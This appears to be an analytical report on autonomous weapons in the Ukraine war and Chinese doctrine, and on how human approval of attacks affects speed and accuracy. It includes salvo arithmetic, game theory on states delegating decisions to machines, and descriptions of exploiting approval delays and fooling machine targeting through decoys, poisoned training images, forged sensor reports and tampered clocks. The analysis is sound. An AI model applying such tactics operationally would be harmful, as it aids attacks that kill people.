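|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, Ukrainian study | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | about 80% | 1.6 to 2.7 times |

The two sources report nearly the same success rate for drones with guidance software but different rates for drones without it, and jamming could explain much of the difference. For example, a pilot without the software might hit with 60 per cent of the drones whose link holds and with none of the others. Her hit rate would be 15 per cent if jamming cut the link in three attacks out of four, and 45 per cent if it cut the link in one out of four. Software that completed 75 per cent of attacks in both cases would make her five times as effective in the first and 1.7 times as effective in the second. The gain from the software should therefore vary along the front and be largest where jamming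 is worst.

Neither set of figures comes from a controlled trial. CSIS interviewed manufacturers as well as soldiers, and companies that sell guidance modules have a reason to quote their best results. According to its study, Ukrainian forces expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at a particular point on it, so an attack that counts as successful against a group of soldiers might not disable a tank. CSIS's headline claim that guidance makes success three to four times as likely is consistent only with the upper end of its estimated success rate for unguided drones.

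Autonomous functions also shorten training, even where there is no jamming. Soldiers can learn to use drones with these functions in between 30 minutes and a day, because they no longer need to fly the last few hundred metres by hand. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and less time to train them, so the shorter training may matter as much as the hit rate.

### Interceptor drones

Defenders use similar technology to chase other drones. Ground sensors detect the attacker, and someone launches an interceptor towards it. With an ordinary interceptor, a pilot then finds the target through the onboard camera and steers the interceptor into it. *Угроза будущего* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Telegraf, reports that Ukrainian crews have brought down Russia's V2U attack drone with interceptors of this kind. It describes them as cheap and as the only effective defence against a drone that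 has no link to jam.

With AI assistance, the software can take over the last part of the chase. The faster the two drones approach each other, the more a pilot needs that help. An interceptor flying at 80 metres per second gains 30 metres every second on a propeller drone flying at 50, so the last kilometre takes 33 seconds and a practised pilot can manage it. A jet-powered attacker flying at 120 metres per second would outrun the interceptor, which would have to meet it head-on. The last kilometre would then take 5 seconds, and the pilot would struggle to correct small steering errors by hand. Russia has also made some Shahed-type drones harder to catch by fitting them with rear cameras for spotting and avoiding interceptors, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, a Croatian article from June 2026.

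Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a more automated project, a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person, "For now", only at the last step. The battery was still in development, so it shows what one builder wants, not what Ukraine has in service. The design would replace 64 pilots with whoever does the last step. If one person did it and needed 5 seconds for each target, handling 64 targets in a mass attack would take 5 minutes and 20 seconds, in which time a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 16 km. Four people would cut this to 80 seconds. Removing the person from the last step is easier to accept for interceptors than for most weapons, because interceptors usually target aircraft with nobody on board, though a mistake could still destroy a friendly drone or, worse, a crewed aircraft.

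### The V2U and the missing modem

Russia's V2U is the most thoroughly examined drone that may choose its own targets in combat. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg over 40 to 60 km. Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted it at a public event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who inspects captured drones, said Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the drone's AI in the process.

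In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U's key feature as its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The hardware is consistent with this claim. The drone carries a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and machine vision, and it navigates by comparing the ground below with photographs loaded before the flight. But these early drones also had a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which operators could use to take manual control (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). The early V2U could perhaps select targets alone, but investigators could not tell from the wreckage whether it had done so.

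Later V2Us were found without the modem. Beskrestnov wrote in September 2025 that he had examined a third V2U without one, and that the drone now had no communication channel. CSIS's Russian study dates the V2Us recovered without modems to October and November.

Nobody can redirect or call off a drone without any communications link, but that alone doesn't prove the drone chooses its targets. It might fly to stored coordinates or look for one particular building. Evidence that it chooses has to come from its software and behaviour. CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program for finding objects in images. CSIS cites a reported case in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Beskrestnov has also described attacks on crowds at a market.

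The May case is weaker than it first appears, because V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems. The seven drones may have had them too, so a person could have redirected them. The claim that V2Us coordinate by recognising coloured markings on each other's wings is inferred from photographs, and CSIS says it can't confirm it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the models would have to be well trained for the drone to pick out Ukrainian forces by itself. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. "Likely" seems right for the V2Us without modems, but no published evidence confirms that a particular V2U chose a particular victim.

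### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Stronger evidence emerged in August 2026, when The New York Times reported on an attack in the south-eastern city of Zaporizhzhia (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). In the article, Ukrainian experts and officers say that operators sent a Molniya drone towards a particular gas station on 6 July, and that it was to choose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, once it was close. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that before reaching the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Three civilians died, including a 19-year-old student.

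Investigators found drones with cameras and Jetson Orins but no antennas, and air defence officers detected no radio signals from the group of about six that attacked that day. The computer's memory was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say this let them read the terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack. That code is the most direct evidence of automated target selection in any of these cases, but only Ukrainian officials and the experts working with them have described it. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its module, but they don't show what program was running on it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, points out that journalists saw and photographed two other drones, and that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

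The deaths are also weaker evidence about machine judgement than the headlines suggested. The drone killed people because it flew into a wall, which a badly piloted drone could also have done. An operator had chosen the gas station, so under the Pentagon's definition someone could argue that the operator selected the target and the software selected only the aiming point, much as a Lancet reportedly picks a weak spot on a vehicle. That argument would not apply to a drone that patrols a road and attacks any truck it recognises, which is what Beskrestnov fears from the V2U.

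Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. It may not have been the first case, because her institution had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties.

Russia appears to be adding the same functions to other weapons. Beskrestnov has reported a modified long-range Geran drone with automatic target recognition and guidance, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. A Jetson can be used to navigate or to track a target that a person chose, so its presence alone doesn't make a weapon autonomous.

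*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, gives a reason other than jamming for this trend. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relay stations, an operator can't steer a drone far behind the front, and can only send it to coordinates known in advance. A drone that recognises targets by itself could hunt moving vehicles there. The study argues that technology is no longer the barrier to full autonomy, because existing computers and software can already search an area and attack without an operator. It adds that even a 25 per cent error rate would not deter a force that launches cheap weapons in large numbers. This explains why Russia might tolerate mistakes, but the figure is hypothetical.

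### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has been cautious in its declared practice but less so in some of its experiments. CSIS's Ukrainian study, published in March 2025, found that people still made the engagement decisions and that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said the drones could track, navigate and guide themselves in the last phase, but were "not at full independent ‘killer robot’ level".

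A later claim contradicts both accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten fully autonomous quadcopters went to the front in 2024 and killed Russian soldiers. If true, these were among the first such killings. But the claim comes from a manufacturer at a press event two years later, and no published wreckage or footage of the attack supports it.

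Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July 2026, told The New York Times that Ukraine had more recently tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. The targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. Fedorov's account is more credible than a salesman's because he was admitting to something that many governments want to restrict. In June 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence ministry, said autonomous target selection was in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. Most of the evidence fits that description better than it fits claims that killer robots are already here or don't exist.

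### China's doctrine, demonstrations and weapons

No recent war has tested China's autonomous weapons, so their use is much harder to judge. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) says it is preparing for "intelligentized" warfare. In its doctrine, armies first mechanised, then connected their forces through information networks, and will next use AI throughout, from sensors to command. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, so the term describes a goal rather than what Chinese units can already do.

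Chinese military writers disagree about the human role in combat. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study for the Center for a New American Security, found that some PLA thinkers expected a point when humans could no longer think fast enough to keep up with combat. Other Chinese authors, including some in the PLA's official newspaper, have argued that AI should assist commanders without replacing them. Because the PLA answers to the Communist Party, it also has a political reason to keep its leaders in control of decisions. These writings show what officers and academics are debating, but they don't reveal what instructions a drone unit would receive in a war.

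Demonstrations are more visible but also give little evidence about control. The state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and film from 2020 shows a truck launching a swarm from a rack of tubes. These displays prove that many drones can take off and fly together, but a viewer can't tell whether each one followed a preloaded route, who would choose the targets, or what would happen under jamming.

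China has had at least one kind of autonomous weapon for decades. In the 1990s it bought the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives at their source without an operator selecting the target. China later displayed a similar drone of its own. China therefore accepts some machine selection of targets, but software can recognise a transmitting radar much more easily than a soldier or a truck, so the Harpy is not evidence of how far China would extend the practice.

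China's documented role in the Ukraine war is as a supplier. Russia's V2U drone consists mostly of Chinese-made parts, and The Insider cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China. However, of the 705 AI-related components from Russian drones that CSIS examined, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9 per cent from companies headquartered in China. China has banned sales of important drone parts to Ukraine.

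### Ground robots with people at the controls

Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown very fast, though the robots have hardly any autonomy. They are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that mostly carry ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, because Russian drones have made these trips extremely dangerous for crewed vehicles. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, or about 800 a day (*112,000 missions since start of year*, 2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 missions for October.

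The trend is too steep to be an artefact, but there are reasons to be cautious about the totals. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment, so they have a reason to record every trip. A count of successes also doesn't show how many robots Russian drones destroyed on the way.

The ground robots almost always have a human operator, usually connected through Starlink, according to Military Times. Ground vehicles face more obstacles than aircraft, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to use autonomous navigation on them. Autonomy is also less useful on the ground because, unlike a drone in its final dive, a robot that loses its link on a supply run can often stop and wait, though it risks being spotted.

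Ukrainian forces have also attacked with robots. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region, dozens of ground robots and small drones cleared mines and fired on Russian positions without any infantry. People operated all of them remotely, according to CSIS. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s expanding robot army can help address manpower shortages* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian brigade claimed in July 2025 to have seized a position and taken prisoners using only robots. Antena 3's *Armata de roboți a Ucrainei începe să prindă contur* (2026) reports that by June 2026 President Zelensky was describing the capture of a Russian position by drones and ground robots alone as a first. Since both captures were presented as firsts, the two announcements may have used different standards, or perhaps neither was checked very carefully.

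In September 2026 Fedorov, now working in the private sector, announced an "Army of Robots" with more ambitious aims. He told Defense News that he was giving himself six months to get a roughly human-shaped robot to achieve something in combat. His goal for the first year was to have robots take over the most dangerous parts of an assault, with no infantry beside them. The Indian Express describes the goals more bluntly, as a humanoid robot killing an enemy soldier and a successful assault on an enemy position without infantry.

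According to the earlier claims, Ukraine has already carried out an assault without infantry. Holding the ground afterwards would be harder for robots. The Indian Express points out that soldiers still have to occupy and secure a captured position, and that robots run short of power and ammunition and need people nearby to recharge and reload them. Fedorov is also raising money for the companies that would build these machines. In an AI-generated film he used in his presentation, the narrator explains that people control the robots from a safe distance. Even if he meets his deadline, people could therefore still be making the decisions in the attack, though infantry would be out of the danger zone.

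### Autonomy by system

| System | Function automated | Human role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Molniya, standard version | following a target in the final approach | marks the target | good: in mass production and wide use |
| Ukrainian drones with guidance modules | recognising and following a target | approves the attack | good for their use; hit rates are estimates |
| Russian Lancet | recognising a target and refining the final approach | selects the target | moderate: one operator's account and the maker's claims |
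| Ukrainian battery of 64 interceptors | most of each interception | last step only | weak: a project in development |
| Russian V2U without modem | navigation and probably target selection | prepares and launches it | good for the missing link; moderate for target selection |
| Russian Molniya tested in Zaporizhzhia | navigation and choice of the exact target | chooses the site | moderate: Nvidia confirmed the hardware; the code rests on Ukrainian accounts |
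| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | search and attack | launches them | weak: one manufacturer's claim |
| Ukrainian system tested in Crimea | target selection | not described publicly | moderate: a former minister's statement |
| Chinese drone swarms | launch and group flight | not visible in demonstrations | weak for target selection |
| Harpy and similar Chinese drones | finding and attacking radars | chooses the search area | good for the function; no known Chinese combat use |
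| Ukrainian ground robots | very little | drives them, usually over Starlink | good for human control; mission totals come from the ministry |

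## How an opponent can exploit the time a human decision takes

Most attack drones in Ukraine still need a person to choose the target, and an opponent who knows this can exploit the delay. They can present more targets than anyone has time to approve, change the situation faster than people can follow, or cut the link between the operator and the weapon. The opponent's gain depends largely on how often the weapon needs human approval.

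### Overload, rapid change and a broken link

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle, usually to use up the defender's interceptors. If a person has to approve every shot, she may run out of time long before the interceptors run out. Cheap decoys make this worse because she has to look at them too.

An opponent could also use dummy vehicles to lengthen the target lists that analysts have to check, which can already be long. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a Ukrainian AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, or about one every 50 seconds.

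When a situation changes quickly, an approval can arrive too late to be useful. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two small drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast against one intruding drone. Radar and a radio detector both had to detect something, a camera had to confirm it, and a supervisor, simulated by a script with an adjustable delay, had to authorise a response. The system launched a response in all 20 runs at each delay of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but in none of the runs with a 20-second delay.

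The intruder stayed in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, and each confirmation expired after 10 seconds, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds to give a useful answer. An intruder that crossed the view twice as fast would leave about 14 seconds. The expiry time was a design choice, and a longer one would give the supervisor more time but let the system act on older information. The runs recorded only whether a response started, not whether it would have stopped the intruder in a real attack.

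A drone can lose its link when it is jammed near its target or when the whole network behind the link fails. In early February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX blocked unregistered Starlink satellite terminals, including those Russian forces had obtained illegally. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. US military intelligence judged that the cut-off had severely damaged Russian command and drone coordination, according to Antena 3's *Serviciile secrete SUA*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

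The Russians had used Starlink to watch the battlefield, correct artillery fire and give orders, as well as to approve attacks. Autonomous drones would have replaced only part of that. The link between the blackout and the advance is also uncertain. The Counteroffensive's *How Elon’s satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, as saying only that the Ukrainian counterattack may have exploited the blackout.

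Ukraine had the same problem eight months later. On 14 October its command reported that drones with Starlink terminals were losing their connection above 160 km/h, and that several operations had failed. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Sources in the Western press blamed the Trump administration, so an ally apparently caused this interruption.

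### A salvo against four ships

The effect of overload is easiest to calculate at sea. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed a simple model of missile battles because the older equations described ships exchanging steady gunfire. In the version that Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, sets out, the damage from one salvo is:

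*ships lost = (missiles fired − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable a ship*

Only accurate missiles count as fired. A "lost" ship is out of action but not necessarily sunk, and sinking a ship takes roughly two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action.

In an invented example, 32 missiles attack four ships, and three hits disable a ship. Interceptors are useful only if launched within the first 60 seconds. Each ship can launch one every 8 seconds, and every interceptor destroys one missile. If the ships fire automatically, each launches its first interceptor immediately and its eighth after 56 seconds. Together they destroy all 32 missiles, and no ship is disabled.

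Now suppose that the ships have the same radars and interceptors, but one officer on each ship has to approve every shot and takes 12 seconds each time. Each officer can approve five shots in a minute, fewer than the launcher could fire. The four ships stop 20 missiles and 12 get through. At three missiles per ship, the attack disables all four.

If the officer instead takes 12 seconds to approve firing at the whole raid, the ship can fire at its own rate after that. It launches its first interceptor at 12 seconds and its seventh at the 60-second limit. Four missiles get through, enough to disable one ship and damage another. If the officer decides while the radar is still tracking the raid, before the first useful shot, the ship keeps its full defence.

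| Illustrative raid of 32 missiles | Stopped by each ship | Get through | Ships lost | Ships lost if a quarter of interceptors miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| One officer per ship approves each shot | 5 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Two officers per ship share the approvals | 7 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| One officer per ship approves the whole raid | 7 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Most of the loss therefore comes from approving each shot separately, not from having a person decide. Adding a second officer helps as much as approving the whole raid once, because two people working in parallel can keep up with the launcher. An officer who needed 4 seconds per shot would cause no loss, since the ship could still launch eight interceptors in time.

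If a person approves firing on the raid as a whole, nobody examines each contact, so the ship would also fire at a friendly aircraft that the computer had mistaken for one of the missiles.

The attacker can do the same calculation. To disable all four ships, they need enough missiles to use up the defence and 12 more to score the hits. That takes 44 missiles against automatic fire, 40 if the crews approve the whole raid once, and 32 if they approve every shot. An attacker who knows that the crews must approve every shot can therefore send 12 fewer missiles than against automatic fire. If they send 32 and the ships fire automatically, none will hit.

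### What changes with decoys, ammunition and misses

The equation assumes that the attacker spreads missiles evenly across the ships, and that the defence stops every missile up to its capacity and none beyond it. It also assumes that each side's weapons can reach the other, and that a force loses fighting power in proportion to the hits it takes.

The even spread matters in the example because 12 missiles are exactly enough for three hits on each ship. If two ships take six hits each, the other two keep fighting. But CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations*, which applies Hughes's equations to a battle between two fleets, points out that evenly spread hits might damage every ship without disabling any. The four missiles that get through after a single approval could hit each ship once and disable none of them.

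Automation doesn't fix the ships' weakness against concentrated fire. If all 32 missiles target two of the ships and the other two are too far away to help, the targeted ships can stop only 16 together, even when they fire automatically. The remaining 16 are more than enough to disable both.

Interceptors also miss. If a quarter of them do, even the automatic group loses two or three ships, as the last column of the table shows. These are averages, and a real raid could go much better or worse. Armstrong tested a version of the model that includes chance against detailed simulations of 486 scenarios, and it generally performed very well. It was less accurate when missiles tended to succeed or fail together, as they might if they all had the same fault.

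A defender's decoys are most useful before the interceptors fire. Suppose clouds of chaff, metal strips that reflect radar, draw off half of the 32 missiles early. The remaining 16 are few enough for the ships to stop even when an officer approves each shot. If the chaff works only on missiles that have already got past the interceptors, it reduces the 12 hits to 6, and two ships are still lost. Because releasing chaff harms nobody, a navy that requires human approval for every shot could still let a computer release it.

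Decoys may make a human check more valuable because ammunition is limited. Suppose that half of the 32 incoming objects are decoys and each ship carries 20 interceptors. Automatic ships that can't identify the decoys fire eight interceptors each per raid and have only four left for the third raid. Ships whose crews recognise the decoys fire four each per raid and have enough for five raids. The check saves interceptors only if the crew can tell the decoys apart from real weapons and has time to do so.

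Hughes also multiplies the defence by a figure between zero and one for alertness and by another for training. In the example, having the officer approve every shot weakens the defence as much as an alertness of five-eighths would. The alertness of a crew that doesn't know it is under attack, like the Stark's, can be close to zero whether or not each shot needs approval, so an attacker may gain more from arriving unseen than from overloading the officer.

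The model can show how an approval rule could lose a battle, but not how often it would. A naval officer named Beall tested it and an older gunfire equation on 14 battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the outcomes fairly well when he entered what had happened, such as how many shots hit and which side was surprised. Hughes concludes that no model, however detailed, can predict a battle without this information. He also warns that results become unstable when salvos are large compared with the number of hits a force can absorb. The example is unstable in this way, since three more interceptors per ship change the result from total defeat to no losses.

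### What an opponent risks by removing people

An opponent who removes the human approval step gains speed but loses a check that the other side would have to get past. The best-known test of how easily people can deceive a machine involved eight US Marines and a DARPA detection system. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retells the story from a book by Scharre. The Marines spent six days helping engineers train the system to detect people. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held fir branches to look like a tree. The system detected none of the eight.

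Scharre attributes the failure to the AI having learned to recognise people walking. A human guard would have been suspicious of a box with laughter coming from it. DARPA replied that the test involved an early prototype and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. The system was meant to warn a squad that people were approaching, not to shoot, and the Marines knew it well, so the story is weak evidence of how often current weapons would miss an enemy. But it shows that people with no special equipment can defeat a detector in ways its designers had not imagined.

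ARI describes subtler methods. In one experiment, researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign in a pattern that made software read it as a speed limit sign. ARI also warns that an opponent could tamper with the images used to train a targeting system, so that it mistakes one kind of vehicle for another from the day it enters service. Neither the software nor its operator would detect the error, because the system would be working as it was trained to.

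In the coastal simulation, Borghoff and colleagues tested how the software handled false information. They switched off the sensors and fed it forged radar, radio and camera reports of a drone that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat in all ten runs for each of two supervisor settings. It launched a response every time the scripted supervisor approved one and never when it refused. A system without an approval step would have responded to the nonexistent drone in every run. But the scripted supervisor refused because the researchers had programmed it to, and a real supervisor who saw the same forged reports might well have approved the response.

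Even without deception, software can fail when conditions differ from those it was trained on. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition was trained mostly on pictures of the Middle East, especially Afghanistan. When American staff tried to use it to follow refugee movements after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. Someone had to notice the problem, and gathering the images took time. If a drone attacked without a communications link in snow that was missing from its training data, nobody would be able to notice the problem and there would be no time to gather new images.

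A fault in shared software is more dangerous than the same fault in one operator. Suppose 100 drones each have a different pilot, and one pilot in 50 mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a rocket launcher. About two drones will attack the tractor. If the same program controls all 100 and makes that mistake, every drone that sees the tractor will attack it, and an opponent who learns this can put out more tarpaulins. No recorded case of such a failure in a fleet of weapons supports this argument, but a similar failure occurred in the simulation. When the researchers stopped the clock on a vehicle's safety board, the board could no longer check whether its sensor data was fresh, and it blocked every command. The vehicle stayed grounded in all ten runs. Borghoff and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could stop those clocks could stop the whole swarm.

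Automatic fire can also hit the force that uses it. Central Command's summary of the Patriot shootdown near Karbala says that the command centre ordered the launch. ARI, drawing on Hawley, gives a different account. After the Tornado was lost, the Army had put its launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a deliberate human step. The officer in charge ordered them made ready, intending only to prepare, but the change of status set off an automatic engagement. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

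Each time the intruder was sighted, an early version of the coastal defence software sent whichever of the two simulated drones was nearer. The nearer drone sometimes changed as the intruder moved, so both ended up chasing it and collided. The safety boards did not prevent the collision because each drone's distance sensor pointed only forwards.

### Does the faster side win?

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that when only one side fights at machine speed, a human review step can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Good evidence for the disadvantage would be a fight in which only one side required human approval and the delay decided the outcome.

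The Cipher Brief says that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and that requiring approval during a saturation attack can lead to more deaths. This is plausible, and the ship example shows how it could happen, but the article gives no figures for losses with and without approval. It also reports officials' claim that drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets Ukraine had destroyed by the end of 2025. Human target selection has evidently not stopped drones from dominating the battlefield. But both armies mostly rely on people to select targets, so the war offers few chances to see what happens when only one side does.

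In slower fighting, remote control has worked for long periods. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while their operators stayed at a safe distance, according to the same article. People reloaded the robots every 48 hours. The operator of a robot guarding a trench rarely has to respond within a second, so the robots' success is little evidence that remote control is fast enough for interceptors.

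The reported Ukrainian test of ten fully autonomous quadcopters in 2024 is closer to the claim. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, describing the principle as "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, people had to send piloted drones afterwards to find out what the ten had hit, and they found a couple of soldiers and a truck. Even if this account is accurate, the test had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether ten piloted drones would have done worse. The method is also usable only where the attacker is willing to destroy anything that matches a target description, which excludes most places with civilians or friendly troops.

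The carrier battles of 1942 offer better evidence that striking first matters. Hughes calculated that one carrier's aircraft could on average put one enemy carrier out of action. By that estimate, three carriers facing two would disable both and lose none if they struck first, but only one of the three would remain if the two struck first. The side that struck first usually did so because its scouts had found the enemy. That search could take hours, so saving a few seconds on the order to attack would seldom have changed the result.

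The recent air combat tests don't isolate the effect of human approval either. AlphaDogfight and the X-62A flights compared AI pilots with human pilots, not the same aircraft with and without a person approving its shots. The DASH experiments measured how quickly officers and software could plan, but no opponent attacked them during the delay.

Wargames can provide an opponent, but their designers usually have to decide how long an approval takes, and that choice may determine the result. In an older example, a naval officer named Cares ran 275 battles with 1,900 missiles in NAVTAG, a Navy wargame, to check Hughes's model. He used it as a simulation without human players, so it could test the effect of missile numbers but not of an officer's hesitation.

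None of these battles, flight tests and exercises shows a side losing because it kept human approval. The coastal simulation comes closest, since a 20-second delay prevented any response but a 10-second delay did not. The closest combat case is the Starlink cut-off of February 2026, but that was a failure of communications as a whole.

This gap in the evidence is only weak support for keeping human approval. Few forces have removed it, so few opponents have had the chance to exploit the difference in speed, and a navy that lost a ship because approval was slow might not publish the reason. Even an honest inquiry would struggle to tell whether the cause was slow approval, late detection or a missed warning. The effect may also be small in many engagements. Scharre, quoted by ARI, points out that a person who only authorises targets doesn't have to steer the weapon, so the delay may be short.

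A fair trial would run the same simulated raids against the same ships under three rules: human approval for each shot, human approval for each raid, and no human approval. It would have to include friendly aircraft and decoys, and count friendly aircraft shot down and interceptors wasted as well as ships lost. Without the aircraft and decoys, the ships that fire without approval would almost certainly look best, because the trial would measure only how well they stop raids.

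Some governments are reconsidering their rules without such a trial. In June 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

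## Why one side's autonomy pushes the other to follow, and how that can escalate

The British official's case for dropping human target selection depends on a forecast about other countries. Robert Work made a similar forecast in 2015, when he expected authoritarian rivals to hand more decisions to machines than the United States would. He was firmer after leaving the Pentagon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Robert Work on DoD’s Use of AI in Weapons Development*, he told an audience that the American military would "have to grasp the inevitability of AI" to succeed against a competitor like China, which was "all in". He also called that military the most ethical in the history of warfare and expected AI-enabled weapons to continue the trend.

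Current American officials are pushing in the same direction. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth is pressing the armed forces to use AI much more widely. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to stop the whole government from using the AI company Anthropic's products, reportedly because the company insisted that nobody use its software for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A Chinese planner reading about that dispute could conclude that the Americans won't wait for a person to approve each shot, which is what the British official believes about his own adversaries. The Chinese and British governments could both act on these beliefs even if they are false.

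### A choice between restraint and delegation

An invented example with two states shows how such beliefs can lead both to delegate. Each state either requires a person to approve attacks (restraint) or lets machines approve them (delegation), and neither learns the other's choice in time to react. Higher numbers mean a better result for the first state. The rival's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

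| First state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 1 |
| Delegation, if accidents cost little | 4 | 2 |
| Delegation, if accidents are costly for a lone delegator | 2.5 | 2 |

When accidents do little harm, only the first two rows matter. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 4 by delegating and 3 by showing restraint too. If its rival delegates, the state gets 2 by delegating and 1 by showing restraint. Delegating is one point better either way, so the state doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival reasons in the same way, so both delegate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

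This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Australian Army article *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* uses a version in which two prisoners who can't communicate each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three years. Subtracting each sentence from four gives the first two rows of the table. Both prisoners testify because neither can do better by changing his choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

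A side that alone delegates decisions to machines might not gain as much as the example assumes. The Australian article predicts that armies without effective human-machine teaming will be at a considerable disadvantage. It cites an estimate that the Islamic State group's grenade-carrying drones raised Iraqi forces' losses by up to 23 per cent in the battle of Mosul in 2016–17. But people flew those drones by remote control, so the case is evidence of an advantage from having drones, not from delegating decisions to them. The extra losses also lasted only until the group's opponents found countermeasures, and an advantage from delegation might fade in the same way.

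Accidents can change the game. Suppose they cut the lone delegator's result from 4 to 2.5, as in the last row of the table. Delegating still pays against a rival that delegates (2 against 1), but restraint now pays against one that restrains (3 against 2.5). The state therefore has to estimate the probability *p* that its rival restrains:

*average result of restraint = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p*

*average result of delegation = 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p*

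Restraint is better when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, which means *p* must exceed two-thirds. The threshold is above one-half because a state loses a full point if it wrongly trusts its rival (getting 1 instead of 2), but only half a point if it wrongly distrusts its rival. It should therefore restrain only if it thinks its rival is more than twice as likely to restrain as to delegate.

This second game has two stable outcomes. If both states expect restraint, both hold back and neither wants to change. If both expect delegation, both delegate and are stuck with 2 each, as in the first game. A small change in expectations can move them from one outcome to the other. A state that sees a 70 per cent chance that the other will hold back expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.35 from delegation. At 60 per cent, it expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.3 from delegation, so delegating becomes the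 better choice.

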